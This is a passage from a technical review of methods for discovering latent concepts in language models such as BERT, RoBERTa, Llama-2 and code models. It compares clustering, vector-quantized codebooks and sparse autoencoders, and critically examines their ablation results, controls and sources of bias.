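| Part of speech | K-Means | 906,000 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| Semantic | Ward | 223,000 | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Semantic | K-Means | 223,000 | 58.8 | 59.7 |
| Semantic | K-Means | 797,000 | 68.0 | 67.2 |
| CCG | Ward | 222,000 | 67.2 | 22.6 |
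| CCG | K-Means | 222,000 | 70.5 | 23.6 |
| CCG | K-Means | 923,000 | 76.8 | 25.9 |

On the same data, K-Means matched or beat Ward clustering on both measures. This is not very surprising, because both algorithms are designed to minimise the same quantity, the total squared distance of vectors from the mean of their cluster. Ward clustering cannot undo a merger, while K-Means can move a vector to another cluster later. K-Means also produced more clusters of medium size.

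Coverage rose further with more data, by 15.5 points for part of speech, 7.5 for semantic tags and 2.3 for CCG between the smaller and larger K-Means runs. The average of these gains is the 8% that Hawasly and colleagues give in their summary, though they attribute it to part-of-speech tags alone. The percentages fit a set of 45 part-of-speech tags, so the larger run found 34 and the smaller run 27. Some of this gain may come from rare tags, because a tag with only a few dozen examples can hardly fill a cluster of its own, and a larger sample has more examples of it. The summary also gives a gain of 26% for Llama-2, but this comes from the word-frequency test described earlier, which changed the mix of words as well as their number.

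K-Means clustered the full data using 13 to 16 gigabytes of memory, while Ward clustering needed several hundred for a quarter of the data. K-Means took 8 to 11 hours of processor time per layer. Hawasly and colleagues also tried the Leaders algorithm, which goes through the data once and merges each vector with an earlier one if the two are close enough. They then ran Ward clustering on the averages. The results were close to those of K-Means, and better on CCG alignment in layers 10 and 11, but this method saved no memory because the researchers chose a merging distance that would fill the 500 gigabytes they had.

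K-Means also did better than Ward clustering in the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R. With the full data, the share of aligned clusters rose from 37.8% to 56.8% for RoBERTa and from 44.0% to 56.3% for XLM-R. Leaders did as well as K-Means for XLM-R.

All these models had been trained to separate the same tags used in the test. The results therefore show that K-Means is good at recovering known categories that lie well apart, but not that it is better at finding unnamed concepts in an ordinary BERT, where the divisions are less clear. K-Means also produces no tree, so a researcher who wants both broad and narrow groups has to run it again with a smaller K and match the two sets of clusters.

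### Phrases and a first look at Llama

The reduced computation let Hawasly and colleagues try two experiments that had been impractical. First, they looked for clusters containing phrases of two to five words in a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. K-Means found many more such phrases than Ward clustering, including some in clusters tied to positive or negative sentiment. Phrases may suit tasks like natural language inference, for which Durrani and colleagues had suspected that single words were too small a unit. However, a count of phrases does not show whether the phrases in a cluster belong together, and an algorithm that processes more text will find more of them anyway. Hawasly and colleagues call these results preliminary.

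Hawasly and colleagues also clustered five layers of Llama-2 and its chat version. Both are *decoder-only* models, which read text left to right and learn by predicting the next token, so the vector for a word contains nothing about the words after it. The chat version had fewer clusters that matched part-of-speech tags than the base version at the first layer, and slightly more at the last. The difference is small, and they suggest that a prompt asking the chat model to tag words might increase it.

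### Vector quantization, step by step

Yu and colleagues replace clustering with a network that learns to compress vectors into a fixed set of codes. In their method, Vector Quantized Latent Concepts (VQLC), the language model itself stays unchanged. A vector h from one of its layers passes through three parts:

1. The encoder turns h into a new vector z with the same number of dimensions. It combines a linear projection with a small correction from a network of 128 hidden units.
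2. The quantizer compares z with the 400 vectors in a *codebook* and replaces it with the nearest one, e.
3. The decoder receives only e and tries to reconstruct h. Its output is ĥ.

Training reduces the loss

|h − ĥ|² + 0.25 × |z − e|²

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook vector that replaces it. Suppose z = (3, 1) and the codebook has two vectors, (0, 0) and (4, 0). Their squared distances from z are 10 and 2, so the quantizer picks (4, 0). If the squared error of the reconstruction is 1.5, the loss is 1.5 + 0.25 × 2, or 2.

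The decoder gives every occurrence with the same code the same reconstruction, so the error is small only if those occurrences had similar original vectors. The error is smallest when the decoder outputs the average of those vectors, and what remains is the spread within the group. K-Means and Ward clustering are also designed to minimise this spread, though all three methods search for groups in different ways.

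Yu and colleagues start the codebook vectors far apart and update them with a moving average. After each batch, a codebook vector shifts slightly towards the encoder outputs nearest to it, keeping 99% of the weight on its previous value. If no encoder outputs are assigned to a code for 100 training steps, they move it to a place where the existing codes fit the data badly. After training, they run the data through the network once more and average the encoder outputs assigned to each code. They later use these averages for concept ablation.

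Yu and colleagues measured the cost on vectors from Qwen2.5-3B, a decoder-only model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Method | Occurrences | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 500,000 | about 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| K-Means | 500,000 | about 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Ward clustering | 100,000 | about 3.5 hours | not given |
| Ward clustering | 200,000 | not given | 229 GB |

Ward clustering failed on larger samples. Its memory figures are for ordinary memory, while the others are for memory on a graphics processor. The memory saving over K-Means comes from processing the data in small batches, so that only one batch has to be in memory at a time. A well-known variant of K-Means does the same and would probably close most of the gap.

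### Why the ablation scores are so close

Yu and colleagues compared the concepts by projecting each one out of the vector the prediction depends on and measuring how much the model's confidence changed. They used film reviews, toxic comments and AG News, a set of short news items with four topic labels. They used versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned for each task, and gave Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 only a prompt. In the table, "Ward" means LACOAT's clusters, and larger numbers mean a larger effect.

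| Model | Task | VQLC | K-Means | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | News | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| BERT | Toxicity | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| RoBERTa | News | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| RoBERTa | Toxicity | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Llama-2 | News | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Llama-2 | Film reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
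| Llama-2 | Toxicity | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 | News | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5 | Film reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5 | Toxicity | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

The methods score almost the same on BERT and RoBERTa, with one exception, apparently because each method removes almost everything that distinguishes the labels. A fine-tuned classifier usually gives its answer a probability close to 1. If an ablation removes everything the classifier relies on and makes every label equally likely, that probability falls to 0.5 with two labels and 0.25 with four, a change of about 0.5 or 0.75. Nearly all the scores for the two models are close to these values, which leaves no room for a better concept to score higher. For the same reason, the scores are little help in judging whether a cluster captures something more specific than "positive" or "sports".

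VQLC averages 0.339 over all twelve rows, Ward clustering 0.333 and K-Means 0.308. BERT on news alone accounts for about two thirds of the gap between VQLC and K-Means. Yu and colleagues do not explain why K-Means does so badly there.

The evidence for VQLC is stronger on the decoder-only models, where it comes first in five of six rows. But the absolute effects are small, and some design choices matter as much as the choice of method. When Yu and colleagues started the codebook from random vectors instead of widely spaced ones, the score for Qwen2.5 on news rose from 0.195 to 0.226, an increase larger than the gap between any two methods in the same row.

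Another problem is that VQLC's concept vectors are averages of the encoder's output, but the ablation removes them from the model's own vectors. Yu and colleagues designed the encoder to stay close to the original space, but it contains a learned projection and rescales its output, so a concept vector may not represent quite the same direction in both spaces. K-Means and Ward centroids don't have this problem. Averaging the original vectors in each VQLC group would make the comparison cleaner, because any remaining difference would have to come from the grouping.

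Yu and colleagues also had three language models rank the explanations for 600 predictions. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the twelve settings, Ward clustering in three and K-Means in one. The three models' rankings mostly agreed, except in the Llama-2 and news setting, where agreement (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1) was only 0.30. The prompt has a slot for each method's name, which might have affected the rankings if the researchers filled in the real names.

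One example shows a difference the judges may have seen. For a news item on a slowing economy and rising oil prices, VQLC returned items on oil prices, economic growth and the bond market, while Ward clustering returned items on jobless claims and factory orders. Both sets fit the label "business", but VQLC's is closer to the news item.

### Concepts that predict a later layer

Another drawback of clustering one layer at a time is that it finds many of the same concepts repeatedly. Each layer of BERT adds its result to the vector it received, so much of what one layer contains is still there in the next. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* addresses this with a codebook that connects two layers. The method, called CLVQ-VAE, is trained to reconstruct the layer 12 vectors of BERT or RoBERTa from those of layer 8. It groups the layer 8 vectors in whatever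 way helps to predict layer 12, rather than grouping the differences between the two layers.

The steps resemble those of VQLC, with three changes:

- The encoder mixes the original vector with a transformed version and can give the transformed part at most half the weight, so the result stays near the original space.
- During training, the quantizer does not always take the nearest codebook vector. It picks one of the five nearest at random and favours closer ones. A vector at squared distance 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one at squared distance 2. This keeps more of the codebook in use.
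- The decoder is a six-layer transformer that sees the codes of the whole sentence. It can also look at the original vectors from the encoder, so some information bypasses the codebook.

The researchers added this bypass so that the codebook would not have to store low-level detail. When they removed it, the concepts became less effective in seven of nine ablation tests and more effective in the other two, both of which used RoBERTa.

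They also varied the size of the codebook for RoBERTa on film reviews and measured how many entries were effectively in use. The number was about 30 with a codebook of 50 entries, 139 with 400, and only 185 with 1,200. The method leaves much of a large codebook unused, whereas Ward clustering and K-Means always return as many groups as the researcher requests. The number of entries in use also depends on the training settings, so it can't be taken as the number of concepts in RoBERTa.

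### Removing concepts from layer 8

In their main test, the researchers found the most important token in each text, looked up its concept, and projected that concept out of the classification token's vector at layer 8. A small probe, trained on the unaltered vectors, then predicted the label from the altered vector. Because this prediction comes from the probe instead of the rest of BERT, the test shows what information the vector contains, but not whether the model uses it.

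For comparison, the researchers removed random directions, and also concepts that the codebook had assigned to other tokens. This second control is stricter than the random vectors in the LACOAT study. They also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data, including on BERT itself, and removed the directions of the ten most active features. These are the probe's accuracies in per cent:

| Removed | BERT, film | BERT, toxicity | BERT, news | RoBERTa, film | RoBERTa, toxicity | RoBERTa, news |
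|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5 | 90.0 | 74.6 | 87.8 | 91.2 | 72.8 |
| Random direction | 82.4 | 90.0 | 74.3 | 81.9 | 91.2 | 68.8 |
| Another CLVQ-VAE concept | 77.6 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 62.0 | 88.9 | 28.6 |
| The token's CLVQ-VAE concept | 53.1 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 5.9 | 61.3 | 9.9 |
| Ward centroid | 77.6 | 75.8 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 38.8 |
| Ten features, single-layer SAE | 73.7 | 90.0 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 91.9 | 13.3 |
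| Ten features, cross-layer SAE | 46.6 | 83.4 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 91.7 | 32.8 |

CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five of the twelve settings, including those with Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Ward clustering had the largest effect in three, a codebook for a single layer in two, and each of the two kinds of autoencoder in one.

The paper's summary describes RoBERTa's 5.9% accuracy on film reviews as a 93% drop in accuracy. But with two labels, a probe that has no information about sentiment should still be right about half the time. This probe is wrong 94% of the time, so swapping its labels would recover the sentiment of most reviews. The removal therefore did not delete the information, but seems to have moved the vectors for positive reviews to where the probe classifies them as negative, and vice versa.

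This can happen because each review loses a different direction. If positive reviews lose "positive" directions and negative reviews lose "negative" ones, the removal leaves a trace of the label. A result from lower in the network fits this explanation. With a codebook that linked layers 4 and 8, removing concepts from RoBERTa's vectors for film reviews raised the probe's accuracy from 53.7% to 70.7%. The researchers suggest that the removal took away noise, but a leak of the label would also raise accuracy.

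The control that removes other concepts is more reliable. For BERT, removing another concept did little damage and removing the token's own concept did clearly more, so the effect is somewhat specific. For RoBERTa on news, even removing another concept lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The codebook vectors in that setting are almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.91, so projecting out any one of them removes most of what they all share. The control also tends to use concepts far from the token's own, many of which probably belong to another label. Like the LACOAT ablation, it therefore cannot separate the effect of a narrow concept from that of its label.

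### What people could read from the clusters

The same project provides better evidence that codes depend on context as well as vocabulary. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" in a negative review had a code for which 91% of the tokens came from negative reviews. In a positive review, it had a different code, with 97% of its tokens from positive reviews. About 76% of the content words that the researchers could analyse in RoBERTa changed their main code with the label, compared with 32% in BERT. This supports the idea that fine-tuned models encode their classification of a sentence in the vectors of ordinary words, and suggests that this happens less in BERT's layer 8 than in RoBERTa's.

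In the word-cloud study, people guessed the model's prediction correctly 78.2% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54.1% of the time with Ward clusters, which is barely better than a coin toss. In the LACOAT study, however, annotators found Ward clusters helpful for most predictions. These results are compatible, because people who already know the prediction can find a cluster helpful even if they couldn't have inferred the prediction from it. The studies also used different layers, and 19 reviews are too few to measure CLVQ-VAE's advantage precisely.

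Language models rated the methods less favourably, with none averaging as high as "fair". On a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good), four judges gave CLVQ-VAE an average of 1.89, a cross-layer autoencoder 1.80 and Ward clustering 1.68. On news, the judges hardly agreed on how to rank the methods.

### One group or several features

Ward clustering, K-Means and codebooks all put each occurrence of a word into exactly one group. The groups are easy to read, but they suit language badly when words share several properties at once. Suppose a model distinguishes ten topics and four grammatical forms independently. A method with exclusive groups needs 40 groups to represent every combination, and with fewer it loses some distinctions. A sparse autoencoder could use 14 features, with two active for each word. It might split the cluster of hyphenated adjectives into one feature for hyphens and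 one for adjectives, which would also settle whether BERT represents the two properties separately.

The autoencoders trained on BERT have 24,576 features, or 32 for each of the 768 dimensions. The encoder computes an activation for every feature and sets negative values to zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, to reconstruct the vector. The training loss adds a small penalty on the sum of the activations to the reconstruction error, which pushes most activations to zero.

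A drawback of this flexibility is that one idea can be spread over several features, and nobody can say in advance how many of them to count as the concept. Allowing concepts to overlap can also produce a very large number of them. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) builds concepts without any training, from the dimensions in which related tokens have the same sign, and reports between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts per model.

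### Is the comparison with autoencoders fair?

Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with published autoencoders for two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. In the main version of the test, they assigned each token to its single most active feature, averaged the vectors of all tokens with the same top feature, and projected out this average. They also tried the top five features, and a more direct approach in which they set the active features to zero and decoded the result. These are the changes in confidence for Qwen:

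| Method | News | Toxicity | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 0.444 | 0.304 | 0.296 |
| Average of tokens with the same top feature | 0.338 | 0.093 | 0.058 |
| Average of tokens with the same top five | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.113 |
| Top feature set to zero | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| Top five set to zero | 0.207 | 0.327 | 0.062 |

VQLC does far better than the top-feature version, but that version is not a fair test of autoencoders. Assigning each token to one feature turns the autoencoder into a clustering method and discards the token's other active features, which are the reason to use an autoencoder. Yu and colleagues also trained the codebook on texts from the task, while the autoencoders are meant to cover all the text the model processes. The prediction depends on the last token of the prompt, which is much the same in every example. That token's most active feature may well represent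 the prompt's wording or position, and the topic may appear only in weaker features.

The other rows partly support this objection. With the top five features set to zero, the autoencoder has a slightly larger effect than VQLC on toxicity but a much smaller one on film reviews. On Gemma, switching off features directly has a larger effect than VQLC on news (0.197 with one feature and 0.229 with five, against 0.180 for VQLC) and a smaller one on the other tasks. Yu and colleagues treat the autoencoders as a complementary method, not a baseline.

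They also credit VQLC with having 74% to 89% of its concepts active on Qwen's test data, compared with 20% to 38% of the top features. This seems to be the share of a method's concepts that appear at least once in the test set. A method with 1,834 concepts will leave more of them unused on a small test set than one with 399, so the figure mainly reflects the number of concepts.

The tests on BERT are a fairer comparison because the codebook and the autoencoders learned from the same texts. The cross-layer autoencoder had a larger effect than CLVQ-VAE on film reviews and news, and a smaller one on toxicity. Part of its advantage comes from the researchers removing ten feature directions but only one codebook vector. Removing only the top feature lowered the probe's accuracy on film reviews to 68.8%, a weaker effect than that of CLVQ-VAE (53.1%). On news, it lowered accuracy to 30.7%, far below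 the 64.9% for CLVQ-VAE. The top feature's effect varies so much between tasks on the same model that it is a poor basis for judging autoencoders by itself.

In the decoder-only models, removing one or even ten autoencoder features had almost no effect. The researchers attribute this to concepts splitting across features. The way they represented a text may also have contributed. Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 have no classification token, so the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens. A narrow feature of one token makes up very little of that average. A cluster centroid also contains the direction that most vectors share, so removing it has a large effect. The type of autoencoder also matters. In Qwen2.5, a design that allows exactly 32 active features per token lowered accuracy on toxicity by 16.4%, compared with 0.2% for the first design.

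### Models of computer code

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* applies K-Means to three models trained on program code: CodeBERT, UniXCoder and DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite. The researchers took 30,000 programs, left out tokens that occur more than 15,000 times (such as brackets and "int"), and made 350 clusters per layer. Code has an advantage over English for this work because a parser can determine the grammatical role of every token without tagging errors.

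In CodeBERT's last layer, 328 of the 350 clusters matched a syntactic category at the 90% threshold, while fewer than a third of BERT's did. But the 328 clusters fell into only 36 categories, half of those available. Programs also consist largely of names that programmers invent for variables and functions, and a parser may label nearly all of these "identifier". If so, a cluster of unrelated names will pass the test easily. The match rates therefore don't establish that CodeBERT captures grammar three times as well as BERT, and a chance baseline would be even more useful here than for English.

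Spelling remains important in the last layer. About 31% of its clusters shared a suffix, under a looser threshold of 80%, compared with about 1% in BERT-cased. One cluster contained variable names that end in "1", such as "tab1", "sum1" and "ans1". Programmers choose names by convention, so a name's spelling can be a clue to its purpose.

Syntactic matches were most common in the early and middle layers of the code models, then levelled off or declined. In BERT, they rose in later layers. A plausible reason is that English words are more often ambiguous, while many tokens in code, such as "public" or "!=", have the same role wherever they appear, so a model needs little context to classify them.

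Fine-tuning had effects like those in BERT. After training on syntax labels, 341 clusters matched a syntactic category, and the share of categories covered rose from 50.0% to 76.4%. After training to detect compilation errors, the number of matching clusters fell to 306 and coverage to 34.7%. Durrani and colleagues had found the same pattern with part-of-speech tagging and sentiment, in a different kind of language and with a different algorithm.

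The researchers also report that all three models share a small set of semantic concepts, with 25 labels accounting for most clusters. Their labelling procedure partly guaranteed this result. They reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 and had a language model choose from those, so any code model would have seemed to use the same few concepts. Comparing which tokens each model groups together would avoid relying on the shared labels.

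Some clusters mix programming languages. One groups keywords that begin a function, including JavaScript's "function" and Python's "def". These share only the letter "f", so the model has evidently learned that they do the same job. After fine-tuning CodeBERT to identify a program's language, the researchers found more abstract patterns of this kind by inspection. This is unexpected, because separating "function" from "def" would help a model tell JavaScript from Python. Counting the mixed-language clusters before and after fine-tuning would give firmer evidence than inspection.

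Clusters also helped explain predictions about code. A method such as integrated gradients may show that the symbol "<" was important, but the symbol can compare two numbers, enclose a data type or open a block of PHP. The cluster containing the model's vector for the symbol can show which use it is. In a user study on language identification, adding the cluster raised the researchers' measure of explainability by 37 percentage points over integrated gradients alone.

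## Do the clusters show how BERT itself organises language?

Dalvi and colleagues write that their method gives interpretations "from the model's perspective". This is true in the sense that nobody chose the categories before the algorithm ran. But the phrase also suggests that BERT itself divides words at these points, and that another algorithm, other texts or other annotators would have produced much the same concepts. A tidy cluster could also be due to the algorithm, the distance measure, the texts or the annotators.

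### Clustering something simpler than BERT

Ward clustering returns clusters for any input, so a figure such as "87.1% meaningful" needs a comparison. Researchers could run the same procedure on vectors that lack something BERT's vectors have. The right comparison depends on the claim:

| Vectors to cluster | What they lack | What it would mean if the clusters were just as good |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's vectors, with each of the 768 columns shuffled separately | any link between the numbers in a vector | the algorithm and the annotators explain the result |
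| Vectors from a BERT with random parameters | anything learned from text | word pieces and the design of the network explain it |
| Fixed word vectors | context | knowing which words occur together is enough |
| BERT's vectors for sentences in scrambled order | normal sentence structure | BERT doesn't need word order to form the groups |

Dalvi and colleagues come closest to such a test when they cluster the context-free vectors of the embedding layer. Groups based on general word meaning are already common there, so these groups don't depend on the twelve layers above.

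Clusters that separate occurrences of the same word depend most clearly on BERT's layers. If each word had one fixed vector, every "9.6" would fall in the same cluster, whether it was a percentage or a sum of money, but footballers or sea animals might well still be grouped together. Sajjad and colleagues have ten occurrences of each word in their main sample, so they could count how many words have occurrences in more than one cluster. That count would show how much of the clustering goes beyond what fixed vectors could produce.

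An untrained BERT would do fairly well on some measures. Its vector for each word piece is random but the same every time. Ten occurrences of "salmon" would therefore still lie close together, and many clusters would match a part of speech. But nothing in the random vectors would put "salmon" near "trout".

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control of this kind on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of left-to-right language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models, on the same models before any training, and on copies with the trained parameters replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. For a lower limit, they also fed the trained models a new random vector for every token, so that a word never had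 the same input twice.

A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. Given a description and some text with highlighted tokens, it had to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the lower limit was close to chance. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

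The features themselves did differ. In the random models, a feature tended to respond to one token or very few, which makes it easy to describe, while features in the later layers of the trained models covered a wider range of tokens. The equivalent for clusters is the number of different words they contain. In BCN, the concept of sea animals covers dozens of words, and it is hard to see how random parameters could group them. The gap in scores was also wider in small models, and BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, is near the small end of the Pythia range.

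Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, provide more direct evidence that training matters. They measured how easily flat boundaries can separate linguistic categories in BERT and related models. In untrained models, separability stayed close to the level expected for categories with no structure.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the interpretation method instead of the model. In one experiment, they built each artificial vector by adding together about 20 features from a known list of 3,200. When the features' frequencies varied realistically, all four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the vectors. But three types found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of which were frequent, and the fourth found 43%. By analogy, low spread within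 clusters is poor evidence that the clusters match real divisions.

They then trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, but kept parts of them at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. One of the controls is only partly random, because it lets each direction move until its cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8. At that limit, a vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 in a direction chosen by training. Even so, the gaps are small enough that the scores are weak evidence of whether an autoencoder found the right features.

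A similar test for clustering would pick 1,000 occurrences at random and assign each remaining occurrence to the nearest of these. If annotators found 80% of the resulting groups meaningful, most of the 87.1% would be due to BERT placing similar words near each other. That would still be a fact about BERT, but it would give no reason to think Ward clustering had found the right boundaries.

### When one number outweighs the rest

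Ward clustering adds up squared differences over all 768 dimensions, so a dimension with large differences affects the clusters more. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) show in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few dimensions, which they call *rogue dimensions*, can outweigh all the others.

Timkey and van Schijndel started from the narrow cone that Ethayarajh found, in which even random pairs of words have a high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they measured each dimension's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In BERT's layer 11, a single dimension accounted for 88% of the average similarity.

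The cone by itself does not distort Ward clustering. If a dimension has the value 100 in every vector, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, but the dimension adds nothing to the distance between any two of them. A dimension can distort the clusters only if its value varies from one occurrence to the next.

Four invented vectors show what happens if it does. The first two numbers reflect meaning, and the third is high for words near the start of a sentence:

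- "salmon", early in its sentence: (1, 0, 10)
- "trout", late in its sentence: (1, 1, 0)
- "Berlin", early: (5, 4, 10)
- "Hamburg", late: (5, 5, 0)

A common remedy is to *standardise* each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary equally. These are the squared distances before and after:

| Pair | Original vectors | Standardised vectors |
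|---|---|---|
| salmon and trout | 101 | 4.2 |
| Berlin and Hamburg | 101 | 4.2 |
| salmon and Berlin | 32 | 7.8 |
| trout and Hamburg | 32 | 7.8 |

With K = 2, Ward clustering of the original vectors puts "salmon" with "Berlin" and "trout" with "Hamburg". With standardised vectors, it puts the fish in one cluster and the cities in the other. The first two numbers in each vector separate fish from cities perfectly in both cases, but in the original vectors the third number outweighs them.

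To see how far this happens in real models, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimension with the highest variance and checked how well the remaining distances predicted the original ones. The results for some of BERT's layers are:

| Layer | Average cosine similarity due to one dimension (%) | Variation in Euclidean distance explained without the most variable dimension (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 15.9 | 99.7 |
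| 6 | 79.2 | 98.8 |
| 9 | 74.3 | 92.5 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 76.2 |
| 11 | 88.4 | 43.4 |
| 12 | 68.6 | 99.0 |

One dimension dominates cosine similarity in most layers, but it has a large effect on Euclidean distance only in layers 10 and 11. The founding study's annotations and BCN avoid this large effect because both come from layer 12. The curves that follow concepts through the layers are more doubtful at layers 10 and 11.

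The figures are hard to apply directly to the clusters for two reasons. They describe random pairs of tokens, while a cluster depends on distances between close neighbours, where a dimension with a small overall effect could matter more. However, rogue dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the input. The filters used before clustering remove nearly all full stops, so the distortion in layer 11 may be smaller for the words that Dalvi and colleagues clustered.

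A more basic problem with treating distance as BERT's own measure of similarity is that two models with identical behaviour could appear to have different latent concepts. Suppose someone multiplied one dimension of the layer 12 vectors by ten and divided the weights that the next step applies to it by ten. BERT would make the same predictions for every text, but that dimension would contribute 100 times as much to squared distances, so Ward clustering could return different clusters.

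A dimension with large differences doesn't necessarily matter more to BERT, even though the scale that training produced is evidently not arbitrary with respect to meaning, since most clusters at this scale make sense to people. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the word predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT.

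Standardising also brought the models' similarity scores closer to human ratings of word pairs, in nearly all layers except BERT's early ones. The upper layers then matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The fall in WordNet and LIWC matches towards the top of BERT could be partly due to geometry, with word meaning still present but outweighed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings test used cosine similarity and averaged each word over at least 200 sentences.

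Keeping the original vectors, as Sajjad and colleagues did, is also a choice, because it gives the most weight to whatever varies most. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting* (2021) found that BERT's vectors vary most along two directions that reflect word frequency. Clusters might therefore partly separate common words from rare ones, especially in a sample with a wide range of frequencies.

Standardising also affects which clusters form, because it gives a dimension full of noise the same weight as one that encodes tense. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that taking the main directions of variation into account could make the analysis more controlled. One way would be to cluster both the original and standardised vectors and place more trust in the groups that appear in both.

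### One neuron, three meanings

The choice of texts can also create an apparent concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT's last layer by looking at the sentences that activate them most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia were statements about events, and began with a date, while those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron encodes.

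To see how common this is, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT-base and represented each sentence by the final vector of its classification token. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. Each set contained the sentences with the highest values on a neuron, the sentences with the highest values along a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random.

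| Sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special role. The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. This average is based on little data, because the counts for neurons add up to only 25 sets.

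In a larger count, too, most patterns from one collection of sentences didn't carry over to the others. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by their value on a neuron and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections. That is still far more than expected by chance, so some directions do have a general meaning.

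Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region for each collection. Sentences close together also tend to be similar, so those at the edge of a region share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. To check the second reason, they compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for neurons with a visible pattern (0.026, on a scale from 0 to 1) than for those without one (0.010). Both values are very low, so they support the explanation only weakly.

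If the explanation is right, it partly favours clustering. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish concepts that lie along a direction from *local concepts*, which exist only as groups of neighbouring points. Clustering looks for local groups and does not depend on directions. The illusion casts more doubt on the 19 neurons that Dalvi and colleagues found for Muslim names, and on ablations that treat a cluster's centroid as a direction. Both would need testing on other kinds of text.

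The clusters depend on the texts, even if BERT represents every word in the same way throughout. Ward's formula gives each possible merger of two groups a score, which grows with the size of the groups. Suppose the average vectors for percentages and for sums of money are 1 unit apart. With 100 examples of each, as in financial news, merging them scores 50. With four examples of each, as in a set of novels, it scores 2. If the algorithm stops when the lowest remaining score is 10, percentages and sums of money are two concepts in the news sample but a single concept in the novels.

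Dalvi and colleagues used news text both to find the clusters and to extend them into BCN, so neither step tests whether the labels hold for other kinds of text. Sajjad and colleagues used the same news corpus. When Durrani and colleagues clustered film reviews, the ranking of the linguistic schemes changed, though their sample also differed in other ways. A simple test would be to assign words from novels or scientific papers to the existing clusters and ask annotators whether the new members fit the existing labels.

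*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this problem affects concept discovery in general, because researchers usually work with far less text than the model trained on. It recommends starting with a small dataset and adding text that seems likely to contain new concepts. This approach would suit BERT well, because the news sample could not show how BERT groups words for topics such as chemical reactions or love scenes.

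### Patterns that readers see, and trees that Ward builds

People can also find meaning where there is none. In the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, at least one annotator saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets. The annotators also differed in how many patterns they reported. Two of the six averaged fewer than 0.6 per direction, while another averaged 1.6.

Over-reading is unlikely to explain most of the meaningful clusters in BERT. Both annotators saw a pattern in only 14% of random sets, while the BERT annotators agreed that 87.1% of clusters were meaningful. The tasks differ, since one used sets of ten sentences and the other used word clouds, but the gap is very wide. Over-reading is a more serious concern for the specific labels, because annotators who correctly see that a group is not random may still name the wrong property, as with "sea animals" and "seafood".

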